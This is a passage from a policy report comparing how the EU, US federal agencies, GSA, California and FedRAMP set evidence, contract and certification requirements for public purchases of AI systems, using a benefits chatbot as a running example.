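Critics of checklists say that staff and sellers fill them in without changing what the government buys. The FactSheet scores support this criticism, as does the Coalition's review process, which Kuehnert and colleagues say focuses on whether sheets are complete. Johnson and colleagues also found that many purchases went ahead even though the seller had not met the city's standards, because the staff who reviewed AI could not stop the purchases.

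According to the same interviews, employees in cities without AI standards often did not know what to ask sellers. One team bought a chatbot without discussing with the seller that it might give wrong answers, and several employees said that sellers did not volunteer basic information. Asking can change a decision, as when a drone company explained where its system was inaccurate and the city changed its rules to keep the drones out of those settings. In another city, an IT director refused a purchase after the seller told her that basic information about its model's performance was "proprietary".

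Unlike most reviewers, that IT director worked under a city policy that already defined the seller's answer as unacceptable and required her review. This suggests that a checklist helps non-experts most when it specifies which answers to reject and gives them the authority to reject them. However, none of these studies compared purchases made with and without a checklist, so there is no direct evidence that checklists lead agencies to buy safer systems.

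Kuehnert and colleagues recommend treating the FactSheet as the start of a conversation and advise the Coalition not to base its quality certification on the sheets alone. When an answer is vague, asking follow-up questions seems more useful than giving it a low score, though in a competitive tender the buyer would have to give every bidder the same chance to reply.

It is harder to find people who can judge the replies. The expert units that Zick and colleagues spoke with could offer close support because their governments bought only a few AI systems a year. If agencies set the levels correctly, they can reserve scarce experts for the substantial-risk purchases. One official said the office was most often asked whether a system was risky enough to need extra oversight.

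Small agencies are the least likely to have such an office. *AI in Criminal Justice* (2026), a Stanford report, describes thousands of under-resourced police departments, courts and probation units that cannot rigorously evaluate the AI tools sellers market directly to them. The Council on Criminal Justice has raised the possibility of central review bodies run by states, regions or professional associations. One competent reviewer could then read a test report for fifty sheriffs, if all were buying the same version for the same use.

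## European Union: model contract clauses for high-risk systems

The European Union's AI Act, in force since August 2024, obliges the maker of a "high-risk" system to produce evidence of its safety before selling it. However, the maker owes most of this evidence to public authorities. The buyer receives instructions for use but has no general right under the Act to see the technical documentation behind them. A group of public buyers supported by the European Commission has therefore published model contract clauses that turn the maker's legal duties into duties to the buyer.

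### How a system becomes high-risk

The AI Act classifies a system as high-risk by its intended purpose rather than by a scoring questionnaire like Canada's. A system is high-risk if it is a regulated product, such as a medical device, toy or lift, or a safety component of one, and product law requires an outside body to assess that product, or if its use is listed in Annex III of the Act. According to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026), this list includes recruitment, credit scoring, life and health insurance, education, biometrics, critical infrastructure, law enforcement, migration and justice. It also covers public authorities' decisions on who is eligible for essential benefits, so the benefits chatbot would be high-risk once it refused claims.

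"High-risk" is a coarse impact level. The maker of a tool that ranks job applicants must provide the same kinds of evidence as the maker of a tool that assesses asylum claims. Uses not on the Act's list fall outside the category, however much harm they could do. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July 2026, gives the example of tools that score applications for public permits. The high-risk duties do not cover these tools, even though bias in them can shut certain groups out of public services.

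A maker can claim an exception for an Annex III system that performs only a narrow procedural or preparatory task, but not if the system profiles people. The maker must document its reasons and register the system. A buyer should ask for that document, because the maker itself decides whether the exception applies.

The Commission's draft guidelines would prevent two other ways of avoiding the high-risk label. A system could be high-risk even if a human takes part in the decision, and a maker could not avoid the label by banning high-risk uses in its terms of use while promoting them in its marketing. Legal 500 reported that the Commission had not adopted the final guidelines by November 2026.

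A buyer can also raise a system's risk level by accident. If an agency buys a chatbot sold for answering questions and then uses it to refuse claims, the agency takes on the maker's duties. The original maker must then supply documentation, describe known failure modes and give access for testing, unless it clearly specified that customers must not turn the system into a high-risk one. An agency that might extend the chatbot's role should check for that restriction before signing.

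### The evidence and who checks it

Under the EU AI Act, the maker of a high-risk system must run a risk management process to identify foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, reduce them, and test whether the measures work. It must use data that represent the people concerned and check the data for bias. It must also document the system's design, tests and limits. The system must keep automatic logs so that someone can trace what went wrong, and people must be able to override or stop it. The Act requires an appropriate level of accuracy but gives no figure.

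The maker then carries out a conformity assessment to show that the system meets these requirements. For nearly every use in Annex III, the maker does this itself. It checks its quality management system (its written procedures for design, testing and compliance), reviews its technical documentation, and confirms that it built the system accordingly. Biometrics is the only Annex III area that can involve a notified body, an outside assessor designated by a member state. Even there, the maker may assess itself if it has fully applied the official technical standards. Regulated products follow the procedure in their own product law. If that law lets a manufacturer avoid outside assessment by applying standards, the manufacturer may do so only if it has also applied standards or common specifications that cover all the AI requirements.

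A chatbot that refuses benefits could therefore reach the agency with nothing more than the maker's attestation.

After the assessment, the maker signs an EU declaration of conformity, attaches the CE marking and, for most Annex III systems, registers the system in an EU database. The CE marking is the maker's own statement that the system conforms. If a notified body took part in the assessment, its number follows the marking, so the buyer can see whether anyone else was involved. Buyers can easily check registration, and public authorities may not use a system that should be in the database but is missing. A certificate under ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI, does not replace any of these steps because it covers the organisation rather than the product.

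A notified body's certificate lasts at most four years for an Annex III system and five for a regulated product, while a maker's own assessment has no expiry date. Either way, the system requires a new assessment after a "substantial modification", which is a change that the maker did not plan for in the original assessment and that affects compliance or alters the intended purpose.

If a system does not comply, the buyer can complain to the national market surveillance authority. The Commission's AI Office takes over this role if the same company developed both the system and the general-purpose model it is built on. The authority can order corrections, withdraw the system from the market and seek or impose fines. A complaint does not get the buyer a refund, so the buyer still needs a contract that provides for one.

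### New dates and late standards

The high-risk duties do not apply yet. The July amendment moved their start from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for Annex III uses and 2 August 2028 for regulated products. Some other parts of the Act already apply. Since August 2026, makers have had to ensure that people know when they are dealing with an AI system, so claimants must be able to tell that the chatbot is not an official. The legal framework for standards, conformity assessment and registration also took effect that month, according to Mondaq's *The EU AI Act*, but the duties that depend on it come later.

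Systems on the market before the relevant date are exempt until their design changes significantly. For systems intended for public authorities, the exemption ends on 2 August 2030 at the latest. The exemption applies to a type and model rather than to each copy. If a company sells a chatbot to one customer in November 2027, it can sell the same model to a public agency in 2029, and the agency would have no legal right to expect compliance until August 2030. A private bank that bought an old credit-scoring model could wait indefinitely for it to comply if its design never changes significantly.

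The European Union cited late standards and late preparation by national authorities as reasons for the delay. A harmonised standard is a technical standard that European standards bodies write at the Commission's request. Authorities presume that a maker who follows it meets the matching legal requirements. Without one, a maker must work out for itself what "appropriate" accuracy means, and the maker of a biometric system needs a notified body unless the Commission has issued substitute specifications.

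Under the amendment, the Commission must have the supporting measures ready "in due time", but the duties will start on the new date in December 2027 whether or not the standards are finished.

### From legal duties to buyer's rights

Jeroen Naves of the law firm Pels Rijcken drafted the clauses, according to *Proposal for standard contractual clauses for the procurement of Artificial Intelligence* (Naves, 2023). The public buyers' group released an updated edition on 5 March 2025, with a full version for high-risk systems, a light version for others, and a commentary. Use of the clauses is voluntary. The European Commission's *Model contractual clauses for the public procurement of High-Risk AI* (2025) carries a disclaimer that it is a work in progress and not an official position, and that buyers use it on their own responsibility. The clauses attach to a main contract, which must still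 cover matters such as price, acceptance and general liability.

The light version is for systems that are not high-risk but could affect health, safety or rights. According to Inside Privacy, buyers can also use it for algorithms that do not legally count as AI. The table compares the two versions, and its information on the light version comes from Wall's *EU model contractual clauses for AI procurement*.

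| Subject and article | Supplier's duty in the full version | Light version |
|---|---|---|
| Risk management (2) | Documented process throughout the contract; tests before delivery, in the buyer's own environment on request | Included |
| Data (3) | Relevant and representative data, with checks for bias | Included |
| Documentation (4) | Technical documentation and instructions at delivery, with updates | Included |
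| Logs (5) | Automatic logs, which the buyer receives when the contract ends | Included |
| Transparency, oversight, accuracy and security (6 to 8) | Appropriate measures, with details in annexes | Included |
| Quality management (10) | Written procedures, available on request | Not included |
| Conformity assessment (11) | Supplier's own assessment before delivery and after a substantial modification | Not included |
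| Correction (13) | Immediate correction, with notice to the buyer | Included |
| Audit (20) | Cooperation with yearly audits | Basic monitoring only |

One definition in the full version helps the buyer more than the Act does. Under the Act, the maker decides what a system's intended purpose is, but in the clauses it is the use that the public organisation intends. If the agency writes "deciding housing benefit claims" into the contract, the supplier has to test the system for that use. (The definition points to Annex B for the purpose, although the space for it is in Annex A, so the buyer should correct the reference.)

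Access to the technical documentation is probably the most valuable right to information. The documentation must let the buyer or a third party judge whether the system meets the clauses, and it includes signed and dated test reports, accuracy figures for particular groups, and a description of any outside models the supplier built on. This is far more than most sellers disclosed on the GovAI Coalition's FactSheets. The supplier must also provide, on request, any information needed to show compliance. But several useful rights are optional, including real-time access to logs, copies of the documentation for internal use, and help in explaining individual decisions. The agency should include at least the logs and explanations, because it needs to be able to find out during the contract why the chatbot refused a claim.

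Under Article 2, the supplier judges whether the remaining risks are acceptable. For the chatbot, this would let a software company decide how many wrongful refusals claimants should tolerate. The agency can make that decision itself by setting a maximum error rate in Annex G, which is reserved for accuracy levels.

The agency may audit the supplier once per calendar year and for any substantial modification. It can bring in an independent auditor, interview the supplier's staff, visit its premises and publish the conclusions. The agency pays for the auditor and also pays the supplier a reasonable fee, unless the audit shows that the supplier broke the clauses. An agency with the budget can therefore raise the assurance level from attestation to third-party audit. But if the agency uses its annual audit in January and the chatbot starts making strange mistakes in June, the agency has no clear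 right to another audit that year. It could add a right to audit after a serious incident to the contract.

A supplier that has reason to think its system does not conform must correct it immediately. After an audit, the agency can set a reasonable deadline for repairs, and a supplier that misses it is automatically in default (in breach without further warning). Whether the agency can then terminate, withhold payment or claim damages depends on the main contract and national law. The duty to repair defects after an audit refers to failures under "this article", which is the article on audits. Read literally, this duty would not require a supplier that cooperated fully with the auditor to repair an inaccurate chatbot, so the agency should change the phrase to cover all the clauses.

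The clauses offer weaker protection against changes to the system. A substantial modification requires new documentation and a new assessment, but the supplier is the first to judge whether a change is substantial. The agency has no right to refuse an update, unlike agencies that use the Council on Criminal Justice's terms. The duty to reassess refers to modifications "by the Supplier", so it is unclear what happens when another company replaces the model that the chatbot runs on. The agency should require notice of every new version, including changes to outside models, and the right to stay on the old version until it has tested the new one.

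### What a buyer can ask for before December 2027

The agency can impose these duties by contract today. It can require technical documentation, logs, audits and a test on its own past cases. It can also ask each bidder to state in writing whether the chatbot will be high-risk under the Act, and why.

A CE marking or declaration of conformity under the Act is more suitable as a contract duty with a deadline than as a condition of award. While standards are late, few bidders are likely to have either, and requiring them for award could exclude a supplier with good test results. If the agency signs a four-year contract in March 2027 for a chatbot already on the market, the supplier might not have to comply with the high-risk rules until August 2030, seven months before the contract ends, unless a special clause requires it. The agency could require the assessment, declaration, marking and registration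 by December 2027, with a right to terminate if the supplier misses the date.

Under Article 21, the supplier normally cannot charge extra for work the clauses require, so bidders will include the cost of that work in their price. Wall thinks even the light version may be excessive in many cases, though he would borrow some high-risk terms for a system whose errors could seriously harm the buyer's business. For the opening-hours tool, the agency could probably manage with a short list of its own requirements, such as correct answers, data protection and notice of changes.

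### The argument against regulation by contract

Albert Sanchez-Graells, in *No meaningful progress on EU model clauses for AI procurement*, doubts that clauses like these can make public AI trustworthy because they contain almost no substantive requirements. Article 8 calls for an appropriate level of accuracy and leaves the details to Annex G, which contains only an instruction to describe the required levels. The annexes on transparency and human oversight are no more detailed, and he found that the 2025 update changed almost nothing.

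No single accuracy figure could suit both benefit refusals and exam marking, so buyers need some choice in how they fill in the annexes. The library of worked-out options that Sanchez-Graells asks for would still give them that choice. But he goes too far in calling the clauses an empty shell, because the duties to provide documents, keep logs, accept audits and correct faults apply even if the buyer leaves every annex blank.

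He next assumes that someone else will fill the blanks, often the bodies that write technical standards. He calls this "regulatory tunnelling" because the real decisions about public protection pass through the contract into standards. He does not trust the standards-writing process to protect the public well, partly because goals such as transparency are hard to express as technical requirements. A buyer can reply that it is free to set a stricter limit than the standard, though doing so takes expertise. Until the standards arrive, the buyer and the supplier have to fill the blanks themselves.

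He then argues that most public buyers lack this expertise and will accept whatever the supplier proposes, while the few who could write good annexes would probably have written similar clauses without the model. The privacy specialist who received performance figures but did not know which were good enough shows that the lack of expertise is a real problem. But buyers need not work alone. A ministry could write one set of annexes for all the local benefits offices that use the system in the same way, which is much easier than finding an AI expert for each office.

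Sanchez-Graells also fears that an agency may believe it has dealt with the risks once it has attached the official-looking clauses. He offers no measurements, but the interviews with US city staff support his worry. They also support the case for giving non-experts a list to work from.

Another weakness is that makers or buyers can use the light version and avoid the stricter terms if they can argue that a system is not high-risk. In 2023, Sanchez-Graells found that the light version had no default clauses on quality management, conformity assessment, correction, registration or audit. Wall lists correction in both 2025 versions, so the gap on correction may have closed, but a buyer should check the text.

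Contracts in general are also a weak way to protect claimants, because the agency and the supplier both want the purchase to succeed, while the claimants who would suffer from wrong refusals are not parties to the contract and usually cannot enforce it. An agency that relies on the chatbot for thousands of claims a week may hesitate to terminate the contract even when it has the right to. Sanchez-Graells concludes that an independent authority should approve public purchases of AI and certify the standards behind them.

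The AI Act, which was still under negotiation when he made his main case in 2023, addresses part of this argument. From December 2027, authorities will be able to enforce the high-risk duties even if a buyer does nothing. But makers will still assess most Annex III systems themselves, and no authority will approve the agency's purchase. For systems outside the high-risk category, the contract will remain one of the few sources of AI-specific duties.

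An approving authority would need the same scarce experts that agencies lack, and if it reviewed every purchase, the opening-hours tool might wait months for approval. Limiting reviews to high-risk systems would make the work more manageable. The agency would still need audit, correction and change clauses, because approval before purchase would not give the agency the logs or oblige the supplier to repair a fault in the third year.

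## United States: federal disclosure and California attestation

The US federal approach is closer to Canada's than to that of the EU, whose AI Act puts its duties on the makers of AI systems. The US government instructs its own agencies, which pass many of the duties on to sellers by contract. In 2025 the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that oversees agencies' spending and management, issued three memoranda to agencies, on using AI, on buying it, and on what sellers of language models should disclose. None binds agencies when they buy for national security systems. California has started work on a simpler tool, a signed statement in which the seller vouches for its own safeguards.

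### High-impact uses

OMB Director Vought's (2025) memorandum *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust*, usually cited as M-25-21, separates "high-impact" uses of AI from all others. A use is high-impact if the system's output is "a principal basis" for a decision or action with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on people's rights, safety or access to services, or on critical infrastructure or sensitive government assets.

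OMB presumes that 15 categories of use are high-impact, including medical diagnosis, bail and parole, risk assessments of asylum seekers, federal hiring, fraud detection and decisions on benefits. If a federal agency bought the benefits chatbot, OMB would presume that its use was high-impact once the chatbot's output became a principal basis for refusing claims. An official who disagrees must explain why in writing to the agency's chief AI officer, who can overrule the official at any time. The agency must also publish a summary of each such decision.

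Human review does not take a use out of the group, but the words "a principal basis" are open to some interpretation. If the chatbot drafts a refusal and an officer signs it after a quick look, the draft is clearly a principal basis for the decision. If the chatbot only finds the relevant documents and the officer works through them, its output probably isn't. The memorandum on buying AI quotes the definition as "the primary basis", which is narrower because a decision can have several principal bases but only one primary one. Agencies should use the wording in M-25-21, because the memorandum on buying AI refers to it for the definition.

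An agency must carry out seven minimum practices for a high-impact use of AI. It can hardly do so without the seller's help, so the last column lists what it would usually need to ask for.

| Practice | What the agency must do | What it would need from the seller |
|---|---|---|
| Testing before use | Test for expected real-world results and plan how to reduce risks | Access to the system, or results on the agency's test data |
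| Impact assessment | Record the purpose, benefits, data, costs and effects on rights | A summary of the training and test data |
| Monitoring | Test and review the system periodically to find harm or changes | Continued access and notice of updates |
| Staff training | Teach operators to interpret the output and manage its risks | Instructions and known limitations |
| Human oversight | Provide suitable oversight and, where practicable, a fail-safe | Controls that let staff override or stop the system |
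| Appeals | Offer timely human review and a chance to appeal, where appropriate | Records that help explain a decision |
| Feedback | Let users and the public comment, where appropriate | A contact who can act on complaints |

A reviewer inside the agency who took no part in developing the system must examine the impact assessment, and a named official must sign to accept the risk. Canada requires no review at Level I, but the US reviewer still works for the agency that wants the system. Vought sets no minimum accuracy, so the official who signs also decides how many errors are acceptable.

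Agencies had until 3 April 2026 to document these practices for their high-impact uses. If a use does not comply, the agency must safely stop using the AI function. Agencies must also schedule reassessments and reassess after any significant modification, which includes any change in the software or its use that makes earlier tests misleading. The federal approval therefore has no fixed expiry date, and the agency needs to hear about changes in time to repeat its tests.

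The minimum practices have two exceptions. The chief AI officer may waive a practice for a particular system if following it would increase risk overall or create an unacceptable obstacle to critical operations. The officer must report each waiver to OMB within 30 days, recertify it every year and publish a summary. A pilot is exempt if it is limited in scale and duration, has the chief AI officer's approval, lets people opt in or out when possible, and follows the minimum practices where practicable.

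The pilot exemption is harder to police because the memorandum doesn't define "limited" numerically. An agency could try the chatbot on 500 real claims in one county and refuse some of them before finishing an impact assessment. The Council on Criminal Justice, by contrast, treats a pilot as an added safeguard for substantial-risk systems. An agency could get the benefit of a pilot without the danger by running the chatbot alongside its officers and counting only the officers' decisions.

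### Testing before and after award

The second memorandum, M-25-22, *Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government* (Vought, 2025), applies these duties to purchasing. Agencies are to make an initial judgement about whether a use is high-impact while they are still working out their requirements. When practicable, they must disclose a likely high-impact use in the tender, along with the documents they will want from the winner. A bidder who learns about the impact assessment only after signing may not have the records needed for it, or may charge extra for them.

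The memorandum applies to contracts from tenders issued since 30 September 2025, and to older contracts when an agency extends them. It excludes common commercial products with embedded AI, such as a word processor that corrects spelling, but probably covers a word processor that customers use mainly for its AI functions.

When comparing bids, agencies must test the proposed systems "to the greatest extent practicable". The contract must let the agency evaluate the system regularly after award, for example every three or six months. For independent evaluations, the agency must use test data it has defined itself. This data should be inaccessible to the seller and resemble real cases as closely as possible.

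The test questions need to stay secret because a seller who has seen them can tune the system to them, deliberately or by accident. For the benefits chatbot, the agency might set aside 1,000 closed claims, have experienced officers confirm the right outcome for each, and remove the claimants' identities. But if the chatbot runs on the seller's servers, the test sends the claims to the seller. The agency can forbid the seller to keep or study them, withhold the answers, and use new claims for the next test. Vought also suggests that agencies consider testing on their own networks, which solves the problem if the seller can deliver the software there.

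An agency may let the seller run the tests instead, but must watch closely and get results detailed enough for someone else to verify or reproduce, if practicable. The agency would need the test cases, settings, marking rules and individual answers, not just a summary such as "Accuracy 96%".

Contracts also have to protect government data, limit the cost of switching suppliers, and support the seven practices for high-impact uses. For updates, agencies are only encouraged to require sellers to meet a performance standard before releasing a new version, or to return to the old version if the new one fails. They need only consider asking for notice of new features. An agency buying a chatbot that refuses claims would be unwise to leave out either term, since each of its test results is for a particular version.

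M-25-22 required the General Services Administration (GSA), which runs much of the government's central purchasing, to develop a shared online collection of AI contract terms, prices and tools within 200 days. Only the federal executive branch can use the collection, so it isn't available to cities. In its 2026 review of 13 federal AI acquisitions, GAO urged agencies to collect lessons from these purchases and apply them to later ones. Thirteen purchases are too few to show how common a problem is across the government, but they can show contracting officers what to watch for.

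### What sellers of language models disclose

The third memorandum, M-26-04, is narrower. It carries out President Trump's July 2025 executive order "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government", which sets two principles for large language models, the systems behind most chatbots. The models should be truthful and acknowledge uncertainty, and they should be politically neutral unless the user asks otherwise. *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (Vought, 2025) explains what agencies must request from sellers to check that models follow these principles.

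Every tender for a language model must request four things:

- an acceptable use policy, which separates permitted uses from forbidden ones
- a model card, or a similar summary of the whole system or its data
- guides or tutorials for users
- a way for users to report outputs that break the principles

Most large developers already publish documents of this kind, so the minimum costs sellers little.

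An agency may ask for enhanced disclosures if its planned use calls for them, and Vought suggests that public-facing models may be such a case. These disclosures cover how training affected the model's accuracy, its standing instructions, its content filters, and any training done abroad or changes made to satisfy a foreign government. They also cover the seller's bias tests and methods, the controls available to the customer, and anything a reseller has added to the developer's model.

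The agency chooses between these two levels of disclosure. M-26-04 contains no questionnaire or threshold, and it does not tie the enhanced level to high-impact uses under M-25-21. So two agencies could buy the same chatbot to refuse claims, and one could ask for far less disclosure than the other. The disclosures also concern truthfulness and political bias, so a model card might show that the model answers questions about elections even-handedly but contain nothing about housing benefit.

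Vought advises agencies to avoid, where practicable, making sellers disclose sensitive technical data such as model weights, the often many billions of numbers that determine how a model responds to an input. This is sensible advice for most buyers. A benefits officer cannot work out the chatbot's error rate from its weights, and the agency would learn much more by testing it on its 1,000 closed claims. Anyone who stole a copy of the weights could also run the model without the seller's safeguards.

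The advice has a drawback in a few cases, because an outside auditor may want to examine a model's internal workings or rerun a disputed decision on the exact version that made it. Canada's directive makes such reruns possible by requiring suppliers to deliver every released version. A US federal agency could instead have the seller keep each version through the appeal period and give auditors supervised access to it, so that the seller doesn't have to hand over the weights.

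A more common obstacle is that agencies often buy language models through resellers, which may know little about how the developer trained them. M-26-04 acknowledges that the information will then depend on the developer's willingness to cooperate. Sellers told Kuehnert and colleagues much the same about the GovAI Coalition's forms. An agency can still require the reseller to obtain the documents before award, and choose another bidder if the reseller does not.

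In an article for Lawfare, Hickok (2026) criticises the memorandum for letting vendors evaluate themselves and for weak scrutiny of existing contracts. The memorandum's text supports both points. The enhanced disclosures include bias tests "conducted by the vendor", and agencies need to amend existing contracts only where practicable, at the latest before they use an option to extend. A contract without such an option could run to its end unchanged. M-25-22 partly addresses the self-evaluation problem, because under it agencies are also supposed to test the system themselves. An agency that asks for the enhanced disclosures but skips its own test would have to rely on the vendor's account.

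If the seller does not meet the requirements and refuses to correct the problem, the agency can terminate the contract for default. To support termination, agencies should label the requirements as "material" to eligibility and payment. The label may also matter if a seller's statement is false, which can carry separate penalties. Agencies had to update their purchasing policies by 11 March 2026. The memorandum lapses in December 2027 unless OMB extends it, so a contract that runs past that date should state the duties in full instead of referring to the memorandum.

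### GSA's contract clause

GSA drafted clause 552.239-7001 to address the lack of standard contract language, and rewrote it twice in 2026. An early version circulated in January, according to Holland & Knight's *GSA Proposes Sweeping AI Data Safeguarding Rules For LLM Contractors* (2026), but the main dispute with industry began with the March draft.

That draft, GSA's *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), covered all purchases of AI capabilities. It gave the government ownership of everything its staff put into a system and everything the system produced, and banned sellers from using that data to train models. The government could run its own automated tests at any time and keep the test questions secret. Contractors had to make a reasonable effort to give the government 30 days of access to both versions before replacing an old version with a major new one. These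 were strong terms for a buyer who wants evidence about the version in use.

The March draft also banned AI components made or controlled by non-US entities, which could have excluded products containing a single piece of foreign open-source software. It let the government use the system for "any lawful Government purpose" and prohibited the system from refusing a request because of the seller's own policies. M-26-04 requires agencies to request the seller's acceptable use policy, so an agency would have collected a policy that its own contract overrode. A safeguard described in that policy might not have applied to the government's version.

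Contractors objected strongly to the draft's breadth and its ban on foreign components. GovWin's *GSA Delays Inclusion of AI Clause in Upcoming MAS Refresh* reported that GSA had planned to add the clause to its main purchasing schedule in March or April, but postponed it to a later update after industry asked for more time to comment.

The second draft, published on 17 June, covered only language models that process government data. Wiley's *GSA Seeks Comment on Updated AI Contract Clause* (2026) notes that GSA dropped the rule against refusals, limited the government's licence to the purpose of the contract, and replaced the ban on foreign AI with a duty to use American systems as far as possible. Mondaq's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* adds that contractors gained protection for trade secrets and a chance to fix problems before termination for cause.

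The June draft was narrower but created new work along the supply chain. It defined four roles (developer, operator, integrator and service provider), each with its own duties, and required the contractor to obtain an attestation from the company in each role. A small firm reselling a chatbot built on a large developer's model would have needed the developer's signature but had little power to get it.

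GSA received more than 75 comments over the summer. Nvidia's Bruce Andrews argued that duties should "follow the data, not the model's authorship", according to FedScoop's *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*. Several commenters disliked the term "unbiased AI principles". Sellers complained that the clause would override their standard commercial terms, which agencies normally try to respect under the federal rules for buying commercial products.

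GSA issued the final clause on 28 September 2026 as a class deviation, which lets it depart from its own purchasing regulation without a formal rulemaking. According to MeriTalk's *GSA's New AI Contract Safeguards Take Effect*, the clause has applied to new GSA tenders since 19 October, and contracting officers may add it to existing contracts. A formal rulemaking with another round of comments will follow, so the wording may change again.

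| Subject | March draft | June draft | Clause in force |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scope | All AI capabilities | Language models that process government data | Purchases in which a language model is a material feature and directly receives or produces government data |
| Foreign AI | Banned, including components | Maximise use of US companies' models | Maximise use of US systems; exceptions for fully open models |
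| Bias and accuracy | "Commercial efforts" to follow the unbiased AI principles | Detailed duties of truthfulness and neutrality | Reasonable efforts towards accuracy and objectivity |
| Companies behind the contractor | Contractor answers for them | Attestation from each of four roles | Best efforts to check subcontractors; terms passed on to those that handle government data |
| Suspension by the government | Until the seller fixes performance problems | Until the seller fixes performance problems | At any time |
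| Seller's share of shutdown costs after termination for cause | Reasonable costs | Capped | Capped at 25% of the order's value |

Industry got much of what it wanted from the final rule, except on commercial terms. Mondaq's *GSA Issues Final Rule On Large Language Model Procurements* (2026) notes that the clause still prevails over the contractor's own agreements. Early reactions reported in Will's *‘Hallelujah’* (2026) included relief among previous commenters and worries about how the clause will work in practice.

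The most useful remaining provision for the buyer is the right to run automated assessments of the model for bias, truthfulness, safety and other factors. The system must also give staff a way to oversee it. If it works through several steps, it must provide a summary of the steps it records, which could show that the chatbot consulted last year's income limits. The clause does not require an explanation of the model's internal reasoning, which any seller would find hard to promise.

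The contractor has seven calendar days to tell the government about a material change that materially increases bias, weakens safeguards or makes the outputs less accurate, so the notice may come too late to prevent harm. If the chatbot handles 3,000 claims a week and an update raises its error rate from 2% to 5%, about 90 more claimants will have received wrong decisions by the time a notice arrives on the seventh day. An agency with a high-impact use should ask for advance notice of updates and the right to test them first.

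The GSA clause mostly protects the government's data and has no levels. It applies the same terms to a language model that gives opening hours and one that denies benefits, if both meet the test for government data. It doesn't cover a conventional machine-learning model that flags claimants for fraud, because that isn't a language model, even though OMB presumes that this use is high-impact. An agency therefore has to determine the impact level under M-25-21 first, then write extra terms for the uses that need them.

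### California's signed statements

In Executive Order N-5-26, California Governor Gavin Newsom gave state departments 120 days, until 28 July 2026, to recommend ways for vendors to attest to their own safeguards for preventing illegal content, reducing harmful bias, and protecting civil rights. These recommendations do not bind vendors. A vendor must provide a signed statement only once a department requires it in a tender or contract, and a bidder should take the exact wording from that document.

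American officials often call such a statement a "certification", even if no outside body has examined anything. The Council on Criminal Justice uses the word this way in its contract terms on nondiscrimination law.

A statement's usefulness depends heavily on its wording. The chatbot's seller could sign "we maintain policies to reduce harmful bias" after writing a two-page policy that nobody follows. The chatbot might still refuse twice as many eligible claimants with limited English as other eligible claimants. Because the seller's statement would still be true, the state would have little to enforce.

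A better statement would commit the seller to checkable facts. The seller could give the chatbot's version, the groups compared, the difference in wrongful refusals and the test date, and promise a new statement after any material change. A small supplier might struggle to produce those figures, so the state could require the full statement only for uses that affect people's rights or income and accept a short one for the opening-hours tool.

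The subjects covered are illegal content, bias and civil rights. These are serious risks, but a chatbot can avoid all three and still misread pay slips at random, so a department buying it for benefits work would have to ask about accuracy separately.

### Documents compared with signatures

Documents give a buyer something to examine, but a system card may run to dozens of pages and describe only the general model, not the product built on it. A signed statement takes a minute to read. It also puts the burden on the party that knows the system best, and if a specific statement turns out to be false, the buyer has clear grounds for complaint.

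The federal government also uses signatures in practice. Legal 500's *GSA's New AI Contracting Clause* (2026) explains that, under the final GSA clause, a contractor may show that it has checked a subcontractor by producing the subcontractor's attestation or existing material such as an audit or a security certificate. Much of the paperwork under M-26-04 is the seller's account of its own tests. Unless the agency runs a test itself, the federal documents may provide little more assurance than a signature would.

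Disclosure and attestation work better together. The chatbot's seller could hand over its test report and sign a statement that the report covers the delivered version, includes the unfavourable results and describes the method correctly. The agency's engineer would then know what to check, and the seller would have a reason to include the bad runs.

Neither approach yet produces a graded certificate. M-25-21 has two impact groups and M-26-04 has two levels of disclosure, but OMB has not connected them, and no one issues a grade that a seller could show to its next customer. An agency can connect them in its own purchasing policy. It could accept the minimum disclosures for ordinary uses. For high-impact uses, it could require the enhanced disclosures, a signed statement about the version, and a passing score on claims the seller has never seen.

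## Cloud and defence suppliers: graded security certification

Two US security schemes already issue the kind of reusable grade that the federal AI rules lack. The Federal Risk and Authorization Management Program (FedRAMP) certifies cloud services for federal agencies. The Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC) grades how well defence contractors protect government information. A company selling a cloud-based AI system to a federal agency may need FedRAMP certification, and a defence supplier may need a CMMC grade almost regardless of what it sells.

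In 2026, FedRAMP began to replace documents with live data, and the Department of Defense (renamed the Department of War by the Trump administration) suspended most of CMMC's outside assessments.

### FedRAMP's four classes

FedRAMP used to sort cloud services into three impact levels, Low, Moderate and High, according to whether a breach or outage would do limited, serious or severe harm. Higher levels required more security controls. The rules FedRAMP launched in June 2026 replace these levels with four certification classes. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *FedRAMP Releases Its Consolidated Rules for 2026* (2026), the classes represent the level of security a service provides. They are therefore control levels, and an agency must still judge how much harm a breach could do before choosing a class.

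The table's opening dates for the redesigned route, called 20x, come from FedRAMP's *Propelling Change* (2026). The incident-reporting deadlines are those FedRAMP proposed in spring 2026, as described in Mondaq's *Leveling Up*. The exact deadline would depend on the incident's severity.

| Class | Earlier level | 20x route opened | Proposed deadline for reporting an incident |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | None (for providers that plan to move up) | 3 August 2026 | 6 hours to one business day |
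| B | Low | 31 August 2026 | 6 hours to one business day |
| C | Moderate | 31 August 2026 | 1 hour to one business day |
| D | High | Not among the first openings | 15 minutes to one hour |

The provider chooses which class to seek. Class A lets it reuse security work it has already done for commercial customers, such as a SOC 2 report. Moving to another class requires a new application, according to Schellman's *Navigating CMMC and FedRAMP Together*, so an agency should not treat a promise to "upgrade to Class C" as a certificate.

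FedRAMP also stopped calling its own approval an "authorization" because people confused it with an authorization to operate, which an agency gives separately before it uses a system. For example, one agency could approve a Class C chatbot to answer questions about opening hours, while another could reject the same chatbot for benefit claims.

### From documents to live data

The traditional FedRAMP package has three main parts. The security plan describes the system's boundaries and connections, and how the provider meets each requirement. The assessor's report gives the results of an outside firm's tests. The third part lists unresolved weaknesses, with a date for fixing each. This is a sound structure for any evidence package because the buyer sees the seller's claims, the outside firm's findings and the known gaps together.

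*FedRAMP 20x and New Certification Classes*, by the hosting vendor GovDataHosting, describes the old FedRAMP method as a written plan that reviewers read at one point in time, with a yearly audit as the main assurance. This evidence goes out of date. A provider could change its settings the week after the audit, and the agency might not learn of it for months. Providers also needed a sponsoring agency before they could begin, which was hard on companies with no government customers.

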